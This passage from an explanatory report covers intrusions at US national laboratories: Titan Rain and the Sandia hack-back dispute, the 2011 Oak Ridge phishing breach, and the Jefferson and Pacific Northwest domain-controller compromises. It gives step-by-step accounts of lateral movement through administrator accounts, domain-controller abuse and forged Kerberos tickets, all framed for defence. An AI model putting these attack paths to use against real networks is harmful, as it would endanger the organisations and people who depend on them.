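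The officials named DOE as a victim, but Graham does not report that they named Sandia, so the evidence that Titan Rain broke into Sandia comes mainly from Carpenter.

Carpenter's evidence is also stronger on where the attacks came from than on who ordered them. As with the Oak Ridge e-mails of 2007, a Chinese address was weak evidence on its own. A Pentagon officer told Graham that it showed only the "last hop" before the target. Carpenter believed he had traced the attacks past any relay. But he had taken control of the main router from his home in New Mexico, so another outsider could have done the same and used the computers behind it for the attacks. He said the FBI never asked him for the passwords that would have let its agents continue the trace from the router.

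The group's discipline, long hours and interest in military files suggested that a state was behind it. An analyst at a large defence contractor told TIME he thought the whole operation was state-sponsored, but that this was hard to prove. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought it looked like a Chinese military effort. He said in *Google.cn Censorship* that he knew people working on the investigation, but called the news reports "spotty".

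Officials at three agencies told TIME that they did not know whether the spying was the work of a government, a private company or many unconnected people. China's government called the accusations "totally groundless", and a US law-enforcement source said China was not cooperating with the investigation.

Later reference works do little to settle whether the Chinese state was responsible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Titan Rain* lists China only as the suspected sponsor, but also describes the campaign as the first Chinese state-sponsored espionage to become public. *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the attacks under 2005. Three of the targets it names match sites scanned that night in November 2004, so the entry may simply repeat the original press reports. The evidence that the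 attacks came from China is fairly good, but the Chinese state's role is still only suspected.

### Watching or expelling

A security team that finds an intruder can shut them out immediately or watch them first to learn how far into the network they have gone.

Shutting the intruder out limits further theft, but against Titan Rain it might not have worked for long. A theft that takes half an hour may be over before anyone reads the alert, and the beacon lets the intruder return. If staff clean one computer but miss beacons on five others, they alert the intruder, who can then change tools before staff find the rest.

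Watching gives staff time to find those beacons. They can record the outside address the first beacon contacts, look for other computers that have contacted it, and disconnect all of them together. Meanwhile the intruder may steal more, and the laboratory would then have to explain to DOE and the data's owners why it let that happen. Staff can reduce the risk by moving valuable files elsewhere or blocking large transfers, although a careful intruder might notice. They should also copy the disks and logs immediately, before the intruder can erase anything.

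Watching an intruder makes the most sense when staff can see all the traffic leaving the affected computers and the intruder can reach little of value. If the logs are incomplete or the computers hold weapons-related designs, shutting the intruder out is safer.

US law generally lets an organisation monitor its own network to protect it, so a laboratory's managers can usually authorise watching an intruder there. They should also involve DOE, because much of the data belongs to the government. It helps to decide in advance who can authorise the monitoring at night, how long it may last, and what would end it early, such as an attempt to open the personnel database.

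Sandia would have learned little about the group's other victims by watching only its own network. Carpenter's program on the router could record connections to many organisations, but to install it he had to access a computer without permission.

### Where tracing becomes breaking in

An analyst can study the laboratory's own logs and the malicious programs left on its computers. The logs may show that stolen files went to a server in South Korea. The analyst can then look up who registered the server's address and ask the owner for help, or give the address to the FBI.

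Logging in to that server, however, requires the owner's permission, even with a password found among the intruder's tools. The intruder had no right to use the server and so could not authorize anyone else to use it. The owner may well be another victim. Installing a program on a router is a greater intrusion because it changes how someone else's equipment works.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). A law-enforcement source told TIME that intruding into foreign computers was illegal whatever the intention. Two other people familiar with Carpenter's case said there was a grey area, and he apparently believed that the Army and FBI had unofficially encouraged him.

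The FBI would also have needed approval from the Justice Department and senior diplomats to do what Carpenter did. A former senior official told TIME that the military had more freedom to enter foreign computers, under a protocol called "preparation of the battlefield". Either organisation could have caused an international incident if the Chinese had caught it breaking in.

These approvals take far longer than a 30-minute theft, which is the best argument for letting victims trace intruders themselves. By 2018 some members of Congress wanted to change the law so that victims could "hack back". But a victim who misidentifies the source of an attack could damage an innocent person's computer. Federal agents also worried that freelance trackers might alert the intruders, or might be criminals themselves.

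### Carpenter's work with the Army and the FBI

Carpenter told Computerwoche that he had regularly entered intruders' systems as part of his job to recover stolen password files and other evidence, and that he had described the methods openly in reports to his managers and to DOE. His lawyers showed the jury many examples. He also gave TIME a March 2004 Sandia memo with instructions for him and his colleagues to think like "World Class Hackers" and retrieve the tools that attackers had used against the laboratory.

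That spring he began passing his findings on Titan Rain to contacts in Army intelligence and continued tracing at night from home. Federal rules barred military intelligence officers from working with US civilians, so in October the Army referred him to the FBI. Within a couple of weeks the FBI asked him to stop entering computers while it sought more authorisation. He said he complied, but he kept sending agents analyses of what he had already found. One agent told him that his information was going to eight open cases.

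The FBI was also investigating Carpenter. The US Attorney eventually declined to charge him, and the FBI would not tell TIME what, if anything, it thought he had done wrong. His FBI contacts stopped speaking to him in March 2005.

Carpenter had told his line supervisors that he was working with an outside agency, but Sandia learned the full extent of his work only when the FBI spoke to the laboratory's counterintelligence staff. Less than three months later, in January 2005, Sandia fired him for insubordination and for using its information outside the laboratory. He also lost his Q clearance, which gives access to nuclear secrets.

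At a meeting before the dismissal, Sandia's counterintelligence chief, Bruce Held, told Carpenter that he would have been "decapitated" if he had worked for Held. Held later apologised and said the remark was a relic of his CIA career. Sandia reprimanded him for the remark.

### The dispute over the dismissal

Sandia argued that it had acted lawfully and that employees who "step beyond clear boundaries" in national security work must face consequences. At the trial, Sandia's lawyers said the lab had worried that Carpenter might be breaking the law, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Verdicts* (2007). That concern was reasonable, because if China had caught an employee of a US nuclear weapons laboratory inside its computers, it might not have believed that he was acting alone.

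Carpenter said that Sandia had ordered him not to tell anyone about serious breaches of national security, and that he was insubordinate only in refusing to obey that order. TIME (2007) reports that the order remained in force even after the FBI asked permission to have him work on the case under its supervision. If so, Sandia turned down a way to put his work under official control. The magazine's reporter criticized Carpenter too, calling him "amazingly pigheaded".

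On 13 February 2007 a New Mexico jury found for Carpenter. The widely quoted figure of $4.3 million covers only punitive damages, which were more than double the $2 million his lawyers had requested. The Associated Press's *Jury awards fired Sandia analyst $4.3 million* (2007) also lists $350,000 for emotional distress, $35,661 for lost wages and benefits, and $1,875 for counselling, which brings the total to about $4.7 million.

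The jury found that Carpenter's dismissal violated a public policy in favour of reporting stolen security information to the appropriate federal officials. His lawyer, Thad Guyer, told FCW that the award proved Carpenter had been right to hack back. But the finding concerned his dismissal for reporting the thefts, so it does not establish that entering foreign computers was legal.

The forewoman said jurors were upset that Sandia had no adequate policies on hacking and no proper record of how it decided to fire Carpenter. Managers took no minutes at the meetings and wrote their account afterwards. Juror Elizabeth Bornholdt, who voted against holding Sandia liable, thought Carpenter could have done more to get permission before going outside the laboratory, but she also thought Sandia had been "lax" about following up when he told his supervisors about the outside agency.

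Sandia said it was considering an appeal, and Carpenter expected the dispute to last for years. He had already regained his clearance and worked on cyber threats at the State Department, which suggests the government no longer considered him a security risk.

### A warning with no approved route

Carpenter's earlier reports on intrusions at Sandia had gone to DOE's incident response team, its inspector general and counterintelligence staff. Sandia therefore had ways to report attacks on its own computers. But Carpenter told Computerwoche that he could not find an approved way to pass on the evidence he had in May 2004 of thefts from other organisations.

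Carpenter said a supervisor forbade him to send the information to counterintelligence or other authorities and told him that the laboratory cared only about Sandia's computers. Before the trial, two of Sandia's witnesses testified that they had met with him to offer a proper channel for the information. According to Carpenter, they later conceded that the meeting never happened.

The refusal was especially odd because some of the stolen files belonged to Lockheed Martin, the parent of Sandia's managing contractor. Even a manager who cared only about the company's interests had a reason to relay that warning.

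Carpenter thought Sandia kept quiet because investigators would have asked how he had found the files. If he was right, doubts about his methods delayed a warning that other victims needed. A laboratory can avoid this delay by letting analysts take such evidence directly to a named counterintelligence officer or lawyer outside their chain of management. The same day, that person could send the victims a list of the stolen files and the addresses the intruders used. They could look into the analyst's conduct separately.

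## Stopping spread from office computers to research systems: Oak Ridge, April 2011

In April 2011, Oak Ridge chose to watch an intruder on its network for four days rather than shut them out immediately. It then cut its staff off from the internet for more than two weeks. The infection had spread from one office computer to others, and two staff members later described publicly what had let it spread and which parts of the laboratory escaped infection.

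### From the first e-mail to the shutdown

On Thursday 7 April, about 530 employees, or 11 percent of the workforce, received an e-mail that seemed to come from the human resources department. It promised information about their benefits and included a link. Zetter reports in *Everyone Has Been Hacked. Now What?* that 57 people clicked the link. US-CERT, a federal team that issued computer security alerts, had warned about such targeted e-mails the day before, according to Route Fifty's *Oak Ridge still without Internet access due to malware attack* (2011).

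The link opened a web page that used a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser to install malware. Microsoft released a fix on 12 April, five days too late. Zetter writes that someone had described the flaw on a public mailing list three months earlier. Silicon UK's *US Nuclear Lab Stops Web Access After Phishing Email* instead identifies it as one a researcher found at a hacking competition. If the flaw had been public for three months, Oak Ridge could have told its staff to use another browser until the fix arrived.

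The link infected only two computers. Some people who clicked may have been using a different browser, and Silicon UK reports that the program deleted itself if it failed to infect a computer. Sources differ on the counts. Threatpost gives 573 recipients, and *Perfect storm for ORNL cyber attack* (2011) gives 48 clicks. Whichever figures are used, between 8 and 11 percent of recipients clicked, whereas about 1 percent of the 2007 messages had worked.

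On Monday 11 April, administrators noticed suspicious traffic leaving a server. According to Hartman, they decided to monitor the affected systems to identify the kind of attack. They had little to observe. In Dark Reading's *Phishing Attack Hits Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, laboratory spokeswoman Barbara Penland says the program cleaned up behind itself and "wasn't very active until just before we shut the door".

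By Friday 15 April other servers had become active too, and the program seemed to be trying to send data out. The security staff recommended stronger action. *Oak Ridge hit by cyber attack* (Hale, 2011) quotes Thom Mason, still the laboratory's director, as saying that the decision to close the internet connection came around midnight.

External e-mail returned on the evening of 19 April, but the laboratory blocked all attachments. Internet access returned on 1 May, and some restrictions on e-mail lasted for more than a month. During the outage, staff used telephones and fax machines more, and some who needed the internet worked from home, according to SC Media's *Department of Energy-funded lab silenced by APT attack*. But nobody could log in to the laboratory's network from home, and outside contractors could not use its systems at all. Technicians quarantined some computers and scanned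 thumb drives for copies of the program.

### What "disconnected" meant

Hartman writes that Oak Ridge disconnected its network from the internet. But Susan Hicks presented the laboratory's experience to network specialists from other sites the following January, and her slides, *ORNL Minimal Internet Experience* (Hicks, 2012), include the line "Did not disconnect from the Internet".

The two accounts probably describe the same event from different places. Hicks says the laboratory suspended its users' e-mail and web access but kept a "minimal presence" online, with some projects still accessible from outside. The public website also stayed up because it was on a different network from the infected computers. To an employee at a desk, the internet would have seemed cut off, even though the laboratory's main links to the outside were still carrying traffic.

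Oak Ridge was able to restrict its connection selectively. If a laboratory can only switch its whole connection on or off, stopping a theft from the office computers also locks out every scientist who uses its supercomputers remotely.

Oak Ridge seems to have worked out some of the details under pressure, however. Hicks told the other sites that they needed to plan in advance. A laboratory should already know who is in charge, who has to approve each step, and how to isolate and rebuild its systems. It should also have a list of the functions that need an outside connection, so that it doesn't have to work out during an attack whether it can still pay its suppliers or call for help. Hicks's list included finance, emergency management, and research for DOE and other sponsors.

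### How one account infected many computers

The program spread from the first office computer to others by using an employee's permissions. Hartman reports that one employee had enough privileges "on that and other ORNL computers" for the infection to spread. Penland described the weakness to Route Fifty as one computer "set up in a way that gave access to our network".

On Windows, a program normally has the same rights as the person who starts it, so one started by an administrator can do whatever the administrator can. Many organisations give technicians, and sometimes scientists, administrative rights over a group of machines so that they can maintain those machines from their own desks.

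With an account of that kind, an infection can spread as follows:

1. The employee clicks on the link, and the malicious program starts under the employee's account.
2. The account has administrative rights on the computer, so the program can install itself permanently and hide.
3. The program uses the same account to connect to another computer that the employee administers. Windows generally does this without asking for the password again, a convenience for people who work on many machines.
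4. It copies itself to the second computer and starts there, again with administrative rights.
5. It looks in the second computer's memory for the login details of anyone else who has used it. If it finds those of a more senior administrator, it can reach that person's machines too.

Hartman's account outlines the first four steps. The fifth is a common technique, but it is unclear whether the Oak Ridge intruders used it. The program needs no further software flaws after the first step, so Microsoft's 12 April fix could have prevented new infections through the browser but would not have stopped the spread between computers.

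The laboratory can break this chain in two main ways. It can give the employee a second account for administration and remove administrative rights from the one used for e-mail and the web. It can also put important machines in an enclave that the employee's office account can't enter. The table compares the options.

| Arrangement | What the program can reach from the employee's computer | How the intruder might get further |
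|---|---|---|
| One account for everything, as at Oak Ridge | Every computer the employee administers | By repeating the process from each new computer |
| Separate administrator account, used on the same computer | That computer and the employee's shared files | By waiting for the employee to type the administrator password |
| Separate administrator account, used only on a computer without e-mail or web access | The same | By finding another software flaw or a careless colleague |
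| Enclave with a firewall but shared accounts | Office computers, plus anything the firewall lets administrators manage | By using the employee's rights through the firewall |
| Enclave with a firewall and its own accounts | Office computers only | By taking over a connection that a user has opened to the enclave |

A separate account would have stopped the program at the second step. The program could still have read the employee's mail and files, but it would have had no rights on other computers. Separate accounts are inexpensive, but people find switching tedious and are tempted to use the more powerful account for everything. The protection also fails if the employee uses both accounts on one infected machine, so the third row is safer than the second.

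An enclave would not have stopped the first few office computers from being compromised, but it would have protected the systems inside its boundary. A firewall is not enough if it has to admit the traffic administrators use to manage machines inside, because the program's traffic looks the same. Morris and Kowalski (2012) drew this lesson in *Jefferson Lab Cyber Security Event* after intruders broke into their own laboratory that summer. They found that firewalls and separate networks had worked, but that the Windows systems and logins also needed to be separated.

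Hicks, a member of the laboratory's staff, reached much the same conclusion about Oak Ridge. Her slides list "insufficient segregation" between business and research, within research, in the infrastructure that business and research shared, and in privileged credentials. They do not identify any research system that the program entered. Hicks was still more candid about the weak separation than the laboratory's spokespeople were with the press at the time.

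The security researcher Dan Kaminsky, whom Zetter interviewed, recommended dividing one large group of servers into islands "as small as is operationally feasible". Machines that used to communicate freely would then have to identify themselves to each other and encrypt their traffic. He acknowledged that this was expensive and that not everyone could do it. Separate administrator accounts cost much less, so they are a good first step for a laboratory with a small budget.

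*Perfect storm for ORNL cyber attack* presents the breach as three misfortunes that happened together: the clicks, the browser flaw, and the "elevated" privileges of one person who clicked. The third was bad luck with only two computers infected, but it would have been likely with many more. If 5 percent of employees had administrative rights over other people's computers, the chance that at least one of the two infected computers belonged to such an employee was about 10 percent. If the browser flaw had worked on all 57 computers, which Oak Ridge was lucky to avoid, the chance would have been about 95 percent.

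### The accelerator that kept running

Oak Ridge's Spallation Neutron Source fires protons at a target to produce neutrons for studying materials. Hartman worked there, and his account is the best evidence of what separating a research system from office computers achieved.

The accelerator's control network had only one connection to the rest of the laboratory, through a restrictive firewall. Staff physically disconnected it shortly after administrators detected the intrusion. They seem to have done so well before the laboratory cut off everyone's internet access, without waiting for the outcome of the four days of monitoring. Central e-mail and web services were badly disrupted, but the accelerator ran as normal, with a one-megawatt beam on target and its safety systems working. Other groups with their own sections of the network also had less disruption than groups on the main network.

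A network boundary matters more for accelerator controls than for an office, because an infection that got inside could do a great deal of harm. Many of the devices that control an accelerator have little built-in security and will carry out a valid command from any computer on the network. Operators often postpone software fixes to avoid interrupting experiments. Some oscilloscopes and other measuring instruments run an ordinary desktop operating system, and nobody updates them centrally. Hartman thought any accelerator network would probably contain vulnerable machines.

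The 2011 attack did not test the firewall very hard, because the program was searching for documents and there is no sign that it tried to enter the control network. The accelerator's experience is good evidence that a research system can run for several weeks without the business network, but much weaker evidence that the firewall would have kept out an intruder who was trying to get through.

The isolation disabled the remote monitoring tools, so staff could monitor the accelerator only from its central control room. Experts could no longer log in from their offices or homes to diagnose faults. Engineers had trouble keeping their development systems synchronized with the ones running the accelerator, and could not make full use of their offline analysis tools.

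Hartman considered the loss of remote access mostly an inconvenience over those weeks, but he warned that the problems grew with time. A large accelerator runs around the clock, and every breakdown lasts longer if a specialist has to drive to the site before looking at the fault.

The isolation also created a new risk. Without a network connection, staff were more tempted to move data on portable drives, which can spread malicious programs such as Stuxnet. Meanwhile, Oak Ridge's technicians were scanning thumb drives elsewhere on the site to clean up the original infection. A laboratory that expects to isolate a research system should therefore decide beforehand how to transfer files, for example on marked drives that staff scan at a single station.

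For everyday operation, Hartman recommended a gateway that gives people outside read-only access to the accelerator's readings, which is all most users need. Direct logins by experts should be "inconvenient by design", requiring one-time passwords or a series of logins through several machines, so that experts use them only when necessary. All of this traffic should cross at one point, like the outside logins at Los Alamos.

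Jefferson had less control over its accelerator's connections. The accelerator network blocked most incoming internet traffic but did not limit outgoing traffic, according to *2011 Review of Cyber Security Event on Jefferson Labs Accelerator*. An infected computer there could have sent data directly to the internet.

### Did the attack stop Jaguar?

Press reports disagree about Jaguar, the Oak Ridge supercomputer. Federal News Network's *How to bounce back from a cyber attack*, a short introduction to a radio interview with Penland, reports that the laboratory had powered it down. eWeek reports that the compromised system had no connection to any of the supercomputers, and Silicon UK reports that they "remained secure". SC Media also described a supercomputer as untouched, but this was a 20-petaflop machine the laboratory had not finished building.

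The computing centre's own figures make a long shutdown very unlikely. *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment, FY11 Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility* (Bland, Hack and colleagues, 2011) reports that Jaguar was available 88.7 percent of the time between 1 January and 30 June 2011, so it was down for about 20 of the 181 days. Excluding planned maintenance, its availability was 93.9 percent, which implies that about 10 of those 20 days were unplanned.

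A shutdown of Jaguar from 15 April to 1 May would have lasted 16 days, longer than the total recorded for either planned or unplanned outages. The centre could in theory have recorded part of it as planned and part as unplanned, but that would leave only about four days for all other stoppages in six months. In 2010, without any such attack, the machine was available 89.2 percent of the time, almost the same as in 2011. Bland and colleagues attribute the missed target to faulty voltage regulators, which interrupted the machine more than twice a week until engineers found a solution in June.

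These figures don't rule out a precautionary shutdown of a few hours or a day. But Hicks lists the supercomputing centre as "not affected", along with a second centre that Oak Ridge ran for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The radio station's introduction links to a news report that Computerwoche also carried, as *Oak Ridge National Lab shuts down Internet, email after cyberattack*. The report's first sentence mentions both the supercomputer and the e-mail shutdown, so the station's writer may have confused the two.

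Jaguar could have kept running even if an intruder had logged in to it, because someone using a stolen account to copy files would hardly affect the availability figures. The data could have been worth taking, since the centre was permitted to process proprietary and export-controlled information as well as open research.

A stolen office password would not have been enough to log in to Jaguar, because the centre also required a token made by the security company RSA. Intruders had recently broken into RSA and stolen data about those tokens, although Zetter reports that the data proved less useful to them than they had probably hoped. An intruder could also have waited on an infected office computer until its user logged in to Jaguar. The laboratory's spokespeople did not explain how investigators had ruled this out, so the evidence that nobody reached Jaguar is weaker than the evidence that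 the attack did not stop it from running.

In August 2011, four months after the attack, the centre still rated the risk that a security failure would force a long shutdown as "low". By then it had installed its own new firewalls. It has continued to run a separate intrusion detection system, and in April 2025 it completed a two-year upgrade, according to OLCF.

### How much the intruders took

Both published figures for the amount of data stolen come from the laboratory. Thomas Zacharia, its deputy director, told Wired that the intruders had taken "a few megabytes". Penland told reporters that the loss was less than a gigabyte, which could be several hundred times as much.

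The statements are compatible, because a few megabytes is less than a gigabyte. Penland was giving an upper limit while the investigation was under way. Journalists then turned the limit into an estimate. Dark Reading wrote of "nearly 1 gigabyte" and SC Media of "as much as one gigabyte". The Council on Foreign Relations later listed the figure in its database as "approximately one gigabyte". The public evidence supports only a range from a few megabytes to a gigabyte, with a named official supporting the lower end.

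Penland told SC Media that the stolen data was encrypted. Silicon UK reports that other DOE laboratories sent experts to help decrypt it, so the intruders, rather than Oak Ridge, probably encrypted it to hide what they were sending. If so, the encryption did not protect the data, and the laboratory may not have known exactly what it had lost when it gave these figures.

The data came from the business and e-mail networks, according to Dark Reading. eWeek reports that one compromised system held a list of the laboratory's past and present projects and the organisations involved in them. The list was not sensitive in itself, but like the visitor list stolen in 2007, it would help an intruder choose the next target.

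Penland did not know who was responsible. The Council on Foreign Relations names China as the suspected sponsor but gives no evidence in its entry. Gunter Ollmann, a researcher at the security company Damballa, warned that organisations often used the label "advanced persistent threat" for ordinary crime. The label seems fair here, because the program searched for technical information rather than bank details, and similar attacks hit other DOE laboratories at the same time.

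### Were four days of watching too many?

Oak Ridge had detected the intrusion unusually fast. The security company Mandiant told Zetter that victims took an average of 416 days to discover an espionage attack. Four days after the e-mail, Oak Ridge still had a chance to contain the infection while it was small.

There was a reasonable case for waiting, because the program was dormant on servers that administrators had not yet identified. Silicon UK reports that administrators cleaned the computers that had transmitted data, then found that more were infected. Richard Bejtlich, Mandiant's chief security officer, said his company looked for every compromised computer and password before removing an intruder. The loss was also small, according to the laboratory.

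A dormant program produces almost no traffic, so four quiet days did not show that the infection had stopped spreading. In his slides, Hicks listed the need for "more comprehensive monitoring" as a lesson and called early detection and containment "crucial". Because administrators could see only part of the network, they were taking a large risk by leaving the intruder in it.

How much harm the delay did depends partly on when the data left. In Zetter's account, the first stolen data went out before administrators noticed anything on 11 April, so the delay did not cause that loss. Silicon UK reported that the program lay dormant for a week before sending anything, which would put the theft near the end of the monitoring period. Mason's description of the final evening also suggests that attempts to remove data increased just before the shutdown. A faster intruder could have finished long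 before midnight, since the Titan Rain group needed half an hour at most.

The strongest argument against the delay is that the employee's account had administrative rights. As long as it could control other computers, each additional day gave the intruder more chances to find an account with greater access. The laboratory could have removed those rights on 11 April and kept watching the infected machines. The intruder might have noticed, but would have been able to reach fewer computers. Administrators may not have known by then which account was spreading the infection, and in that case they had even less reason to assume they could track it.

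Four days was therefore probably too long to leave the office network unchanged, although watching for a day or two would have been defensible if the account had been restricted. The accelerator's staff took a better approach by disconnecting the system they most needed to protect and letting the investigation continue elsewhere. An earlier shutdown would have left the laboratory with fewer infected computers to find, but it might still have spent two weeks offline because it would still have had to check its computers.

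Idaho National Laboratory acted faster after a breach in 2020. Intruders got in through an application in the internet-facing zone of its network, according to FedTech (2026). The laboratory identified the activity within 24 hours and disconnected that zone from the internet while it investigated, MeriTalk reports. The decision was presumably easier than Oak Ridge's, because the affected applications were already in a separate zone and Idaho could isolate them without cutting off everyone's e-mail.

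## Rebuilding after intruders control the login system: Pacific Northwest and Jefferson, July 2011

At Oak Ridge in April 2011, the infection spread through one employee's administrative rights. That summer, intruders at two other DOE laboratories took control of the Windows login system, which gave them much wider access and made the cleanup harder.

Pacific Northwest and Jefferson laboratories both cut most of their internet connections on 1 July 2011. Pacific Northwest, in Washington State, had about 4,900 staff and did roughly half its work in national and homeland security, according to Route Fifty's *Hack of Energy's Pacific Northwest lab exploited zero-day vulnerability* (2011). Jefferson, in Virginia, runs a particle accelerator for about 1,300 nuclear physicists around the world and does no classified work, according to Route Fifty's *Energy lab restoring website, investigating attack*.

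### What an intruder gains with a domain controller

Windows groups an organisation's computers and accounts into a domain. A database called Active Directory lists them, and each domain controller holds a copy and checks logins against it. Large organisations often join several domains into a forest, and the first domain in it is the root.

Suppose a laboratory puts its design computers behind a firewall and lets only six engineers use them. If those computers belong to the same domain as the office computers, an intruder who controls a domain controller can get in as follows:

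1. The intruder looks up which group of accounts may use the design computers.
2. They add an account of their own to that group, or reset the password of one of the six engineers.
3. They log in through the enclave's approved entrance. The design computer checks the account with the domain controller, which approves it.

The intruder may not need to log in. Domain controllers distribute settings to every computer in the domain, and a setting can make those computers run a program. The design computers fetch their settings through the firewall, which must allow this traffic for the domain to work.

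Forged Kerberos tickets are a third route. Domain controllers use the key of one account, KRBTGT, to encrypt and sign every ticket in the domain, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. An intruder who copies that key can make a ticket in anyone's name. Changing the staff's passwords does not stop this, because the forged tickets depend only on the KRBTGT key.

The damage is also difficult to undo. Domain controllers copy changes from each other, so a hidden administrator account will spread even to a newly installed controller. Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* advises that an organisation can fully trust the controllers' database again only if it has a known good backup or a record of every change the intruder made.

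### Five weeks at Jefferson

Jefferson's press office released no details of the attack, but its technical staff later described it to colleagues at other laboratories. The main accounts are slides by Morris and Kowalski and McGuckin's slides, *Review of Cyber-Security Event on Jefferson Lab’s Accelerator Network*. McGuckin, who helped run the accelerator's computers, warned that the investigation was still under way and that he could not discuss many aspects of it.

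Morris and Kowalski trace the attack to mid-April 2011, when someone appears to have started targeting several DOE sites. Oak Ridge was hit at about that time, but Morris and Kowalski do not link the two cases. On 24 May the intruders broke into two of Jefferson's public web servers. Morris and Kowalski describe the next five weeks as reconnaissance, while McGuckin's timeline has "no activity" for those weeks, perhaps because the intruders left few traces. On 28 June the intruders obtained domain administrator rights, which gave them control of the laboratory's Windows systems. They copied data out early in the morning on 29 and 30 June, and staff detected the attack later on the morning of the 30th.

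The intruders needed 35 days to gain control and about two more to take what they wanted. Staff had weeks to notice the quiet activity before the intruders gained control, but very little time afterward.

The timing may have been deliberate. Lüders (2011), in *Summary of the Control System Cyber-Security (CS)2/HEP Workshop*, describes an attack on an unnamed US site that closely matches Jefferson's, and remarks that the intruders gained their extra privileges just in time for the 4 July holiday weekend. He credits prompt detection with preventing further misuse. Jefferson's spokesman also said the laboratory had detected the attack early. The intruders had by then been inside for five weeks and had taken data, though the detection did limit the theft. The laboratory has not disclosed what they took or how much.

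Staff blocked access in three stages:

1. On the morning of 30 June, they cut internet access for all areas with sensitive information. They also told the laboratory's leaders and DOE, and began to analyse the attack.
2. That afternoon, they blocked everything except incoming traffic and e-mail, and increased their monitoring.
3. On the afternoon of 1 July, they learned that Pacific Northwest was also under attack. They then blocked all internet access except e-mail and limited access to the LQCD clusters, which physicists use to calculate how quarks bind together.

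The decision to start with the sensitive areas protected the most valuable data while disrupting few people. The second stage was less secure than it might appear, because incoming connections also carry data back out. An intruder with a working login could in principle have kept copying files until the next afternoon.

The research clusters kept running. Roy Whitney, the laboratory's chief information officer, e-mailed notices to staff throughout the recovery. In *Network Status 7/4-5*, Whitney (2011) told scientists that they could submit jobs to run overnight while the network was down. He reported only one interruption to the clusters, on 6 July, when a thunderstorm cut the power twice and staff had to shut the clusters down until morning, according to his notice that evening.

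Staff kept the clusters open, which suggests they did not think the intruders had entered them, though nobody has confirmed this publicly. Such clusters usually run Linux, so a Windows domain administrator would not automatically control them. But if a physicist used the same password for Windows and the clusters, an intruder who had captured it on a Windows computer could have tried it on the clusters.

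### Two intrusions at Pacific Northwest

Pacific Northwest suffered two intrusions at once. Its chief information officer, Jerry Johnson, spoke to reporters in July and described the case in more detail at a conference that September.

The first intrusion at Pacific Northwest began on some of the laboratory's public web servers. These held only public information, so federal standards required only minimal security for them. The intruders exploited an undisclosed flaw in the servers and planted code that infected visitors through a zero-day flaw in Adobe Flash, a program that many browsers then used for video and animation. Some visitors were the laboratory's own staff, on a better protected part of the network. In Dark Reading's *Attack On Pacific Northwest National Lab Started At Public Web Servers*, Johnson explains that the staff had assumed the server was as well protected as their own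 computers.

A firewall between a public web server and office computers would normally stop the server from connecting to them. It would have been little use here, because the employees' browsers opened the connections.

The server ran ColdFusion, a web technology the laboratory rarely used, so it got less attention than the main systems. According to Dark Reading's *7 Lessons*, the intruders spent weeks scouting the network from the infected office computers. But Johnson said in July that they had not managed to move to other computers or gain greater privileges. They also infected computers belonging to other DOE contractors on the site and then ignored them, which convinced him that the laboratory itself was their target.

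The second intrusion did more damage. A different group of hackers used spear phishing against a major partner that shared network resources with Pacific Northwest. They obtained a privileged account there and took over a root domain controller that the two organisations shared. The laboratory's login system already accepted the partner's accounts, so the hackers did not have to break through its outer defences. SpecterOps' *Domain of Thrones* advises defenders who find a compromised root controller to treat the controllers of the domains below it as possibly compromised too.

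Johnson has not named the partner. In July he described it as another laboratory, and Dark Reading's sources said it was not Jefferson. Battelle, Pacific Northwest's managing contractor, also came under attack on 1 July and shut down its e-mail and outside access for the weekend. Battelle is therefore an obvious candidate, but no one has publicly confirmed it. Johnson told reporters on 12 July that the attack "did not include a spear-phishing element". He may have meant only the attack on his own staff, or investigators may not yet have traced the partner's breach.

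The second group triggered an alarm when it tried to recreate accounts and raise their privileges, and the laboratory decided within hours to disconnect its network. Such alarms are inexpensive and useful because legitimate changes to powerful accounts are rare enough for someone to check each one. At Jefferson, a similar alarm on 28 June might have exposed the intruders before they took any data. It would not have helped if they had stolen an existing administrator's password, because they would not have needed to change any account.

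Pacific Northwest said the intruders had not accessed any classified or sensitive information. As in other cases, it said this while still investigating. On 12 July, Johnson's team was still looking for compromised systems and dormant malware.

### The order of rebuilding

When Jefferson began to rebuild, it already had detailed plans for a year and a half of security improvements. On 2 and 3 July, its staff compressed them into a project of five to eight days. A laboratory without such plans would have had to design its new network while intruders might still have been in the old one.

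The order of the main steps mattered, because each new credential is only as trustworthy as the system that issues it:

1. **A new Windows domain.** Staff switched to it on the evening of 7 July. They built new servers with the latest operating systems and planned to remove administrative rights from everyone's desktop account.
2. **A new certificate authority.** This is the system that issues the digital certificates on staff smart cards. An intruder who had copied its key could have made a valid card in anyone's name, so the laboratory needed a new authority before it could issue new cards.
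3. **New smart cards.** Staff who used them began collecting replacements in person on 8 July.
4. **New passwords.** Staff and outside users changed these between 9 and 11 July.
5. **Internet services.** The laboratory restored most of these in stages from 11 July.

In a notice on the night of 7 July, Whitney told people not to change their passwords until they received instructions. The intruders could have obtained a new password if any part of the old system was still in use.

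On Saturday, 9 July, Whitney announced that the laboratory would reconnect to the internet if enough people changed their passwords by 3 p.m. on Monday, about 45 hours later. Otherwise it would wait another day. Anyone who missed the deadline would have to telephone the helpdesk to get their account back. Enough people met the deadline. Disabling the other accounts also shut off dormant ones that an intruder could have used without anyone noticing.

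People could change their passwords from outside the laboratory through a web page, so an intruder with someone's old password might have used that page to choose the new one and keep access to the account. Whitney asked anyone whose change failed to tell the helpdesk immediately, which would have helped expose such a takeover.

The handling of desktops was probably the weakest part of the plan. Whitney asked Windows users to log off but leave their computers on and connected overnight, presumably so that technicians could move them to the new domain. In *Network Status 7/7 ~4pm*, Whitney (2011) listed finding and rebuilding compromised desktops as a later step, so some infected machines may have joined the new domain. Microsoft now advises against moving any computer out of a compromised domain and recommends fresh installations instead. Fresh installations would have been safer but would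 have kept the laboratory offline longer.

Pacific Northwest "reconstructed" its domain controller over the holiday weekend and reinstalled the software on affected computers, according to Dark Reading. It is unclear whether the laboratory created a new domain or reinstalled the controller in the old one. Reinstalling it would have been risky, because another controller could have copied the intruders' changes back to it. However, the alarm had gone off while the intruders were changing accounts, so the laboratory may have had a good enough record of the changes to reverse them.

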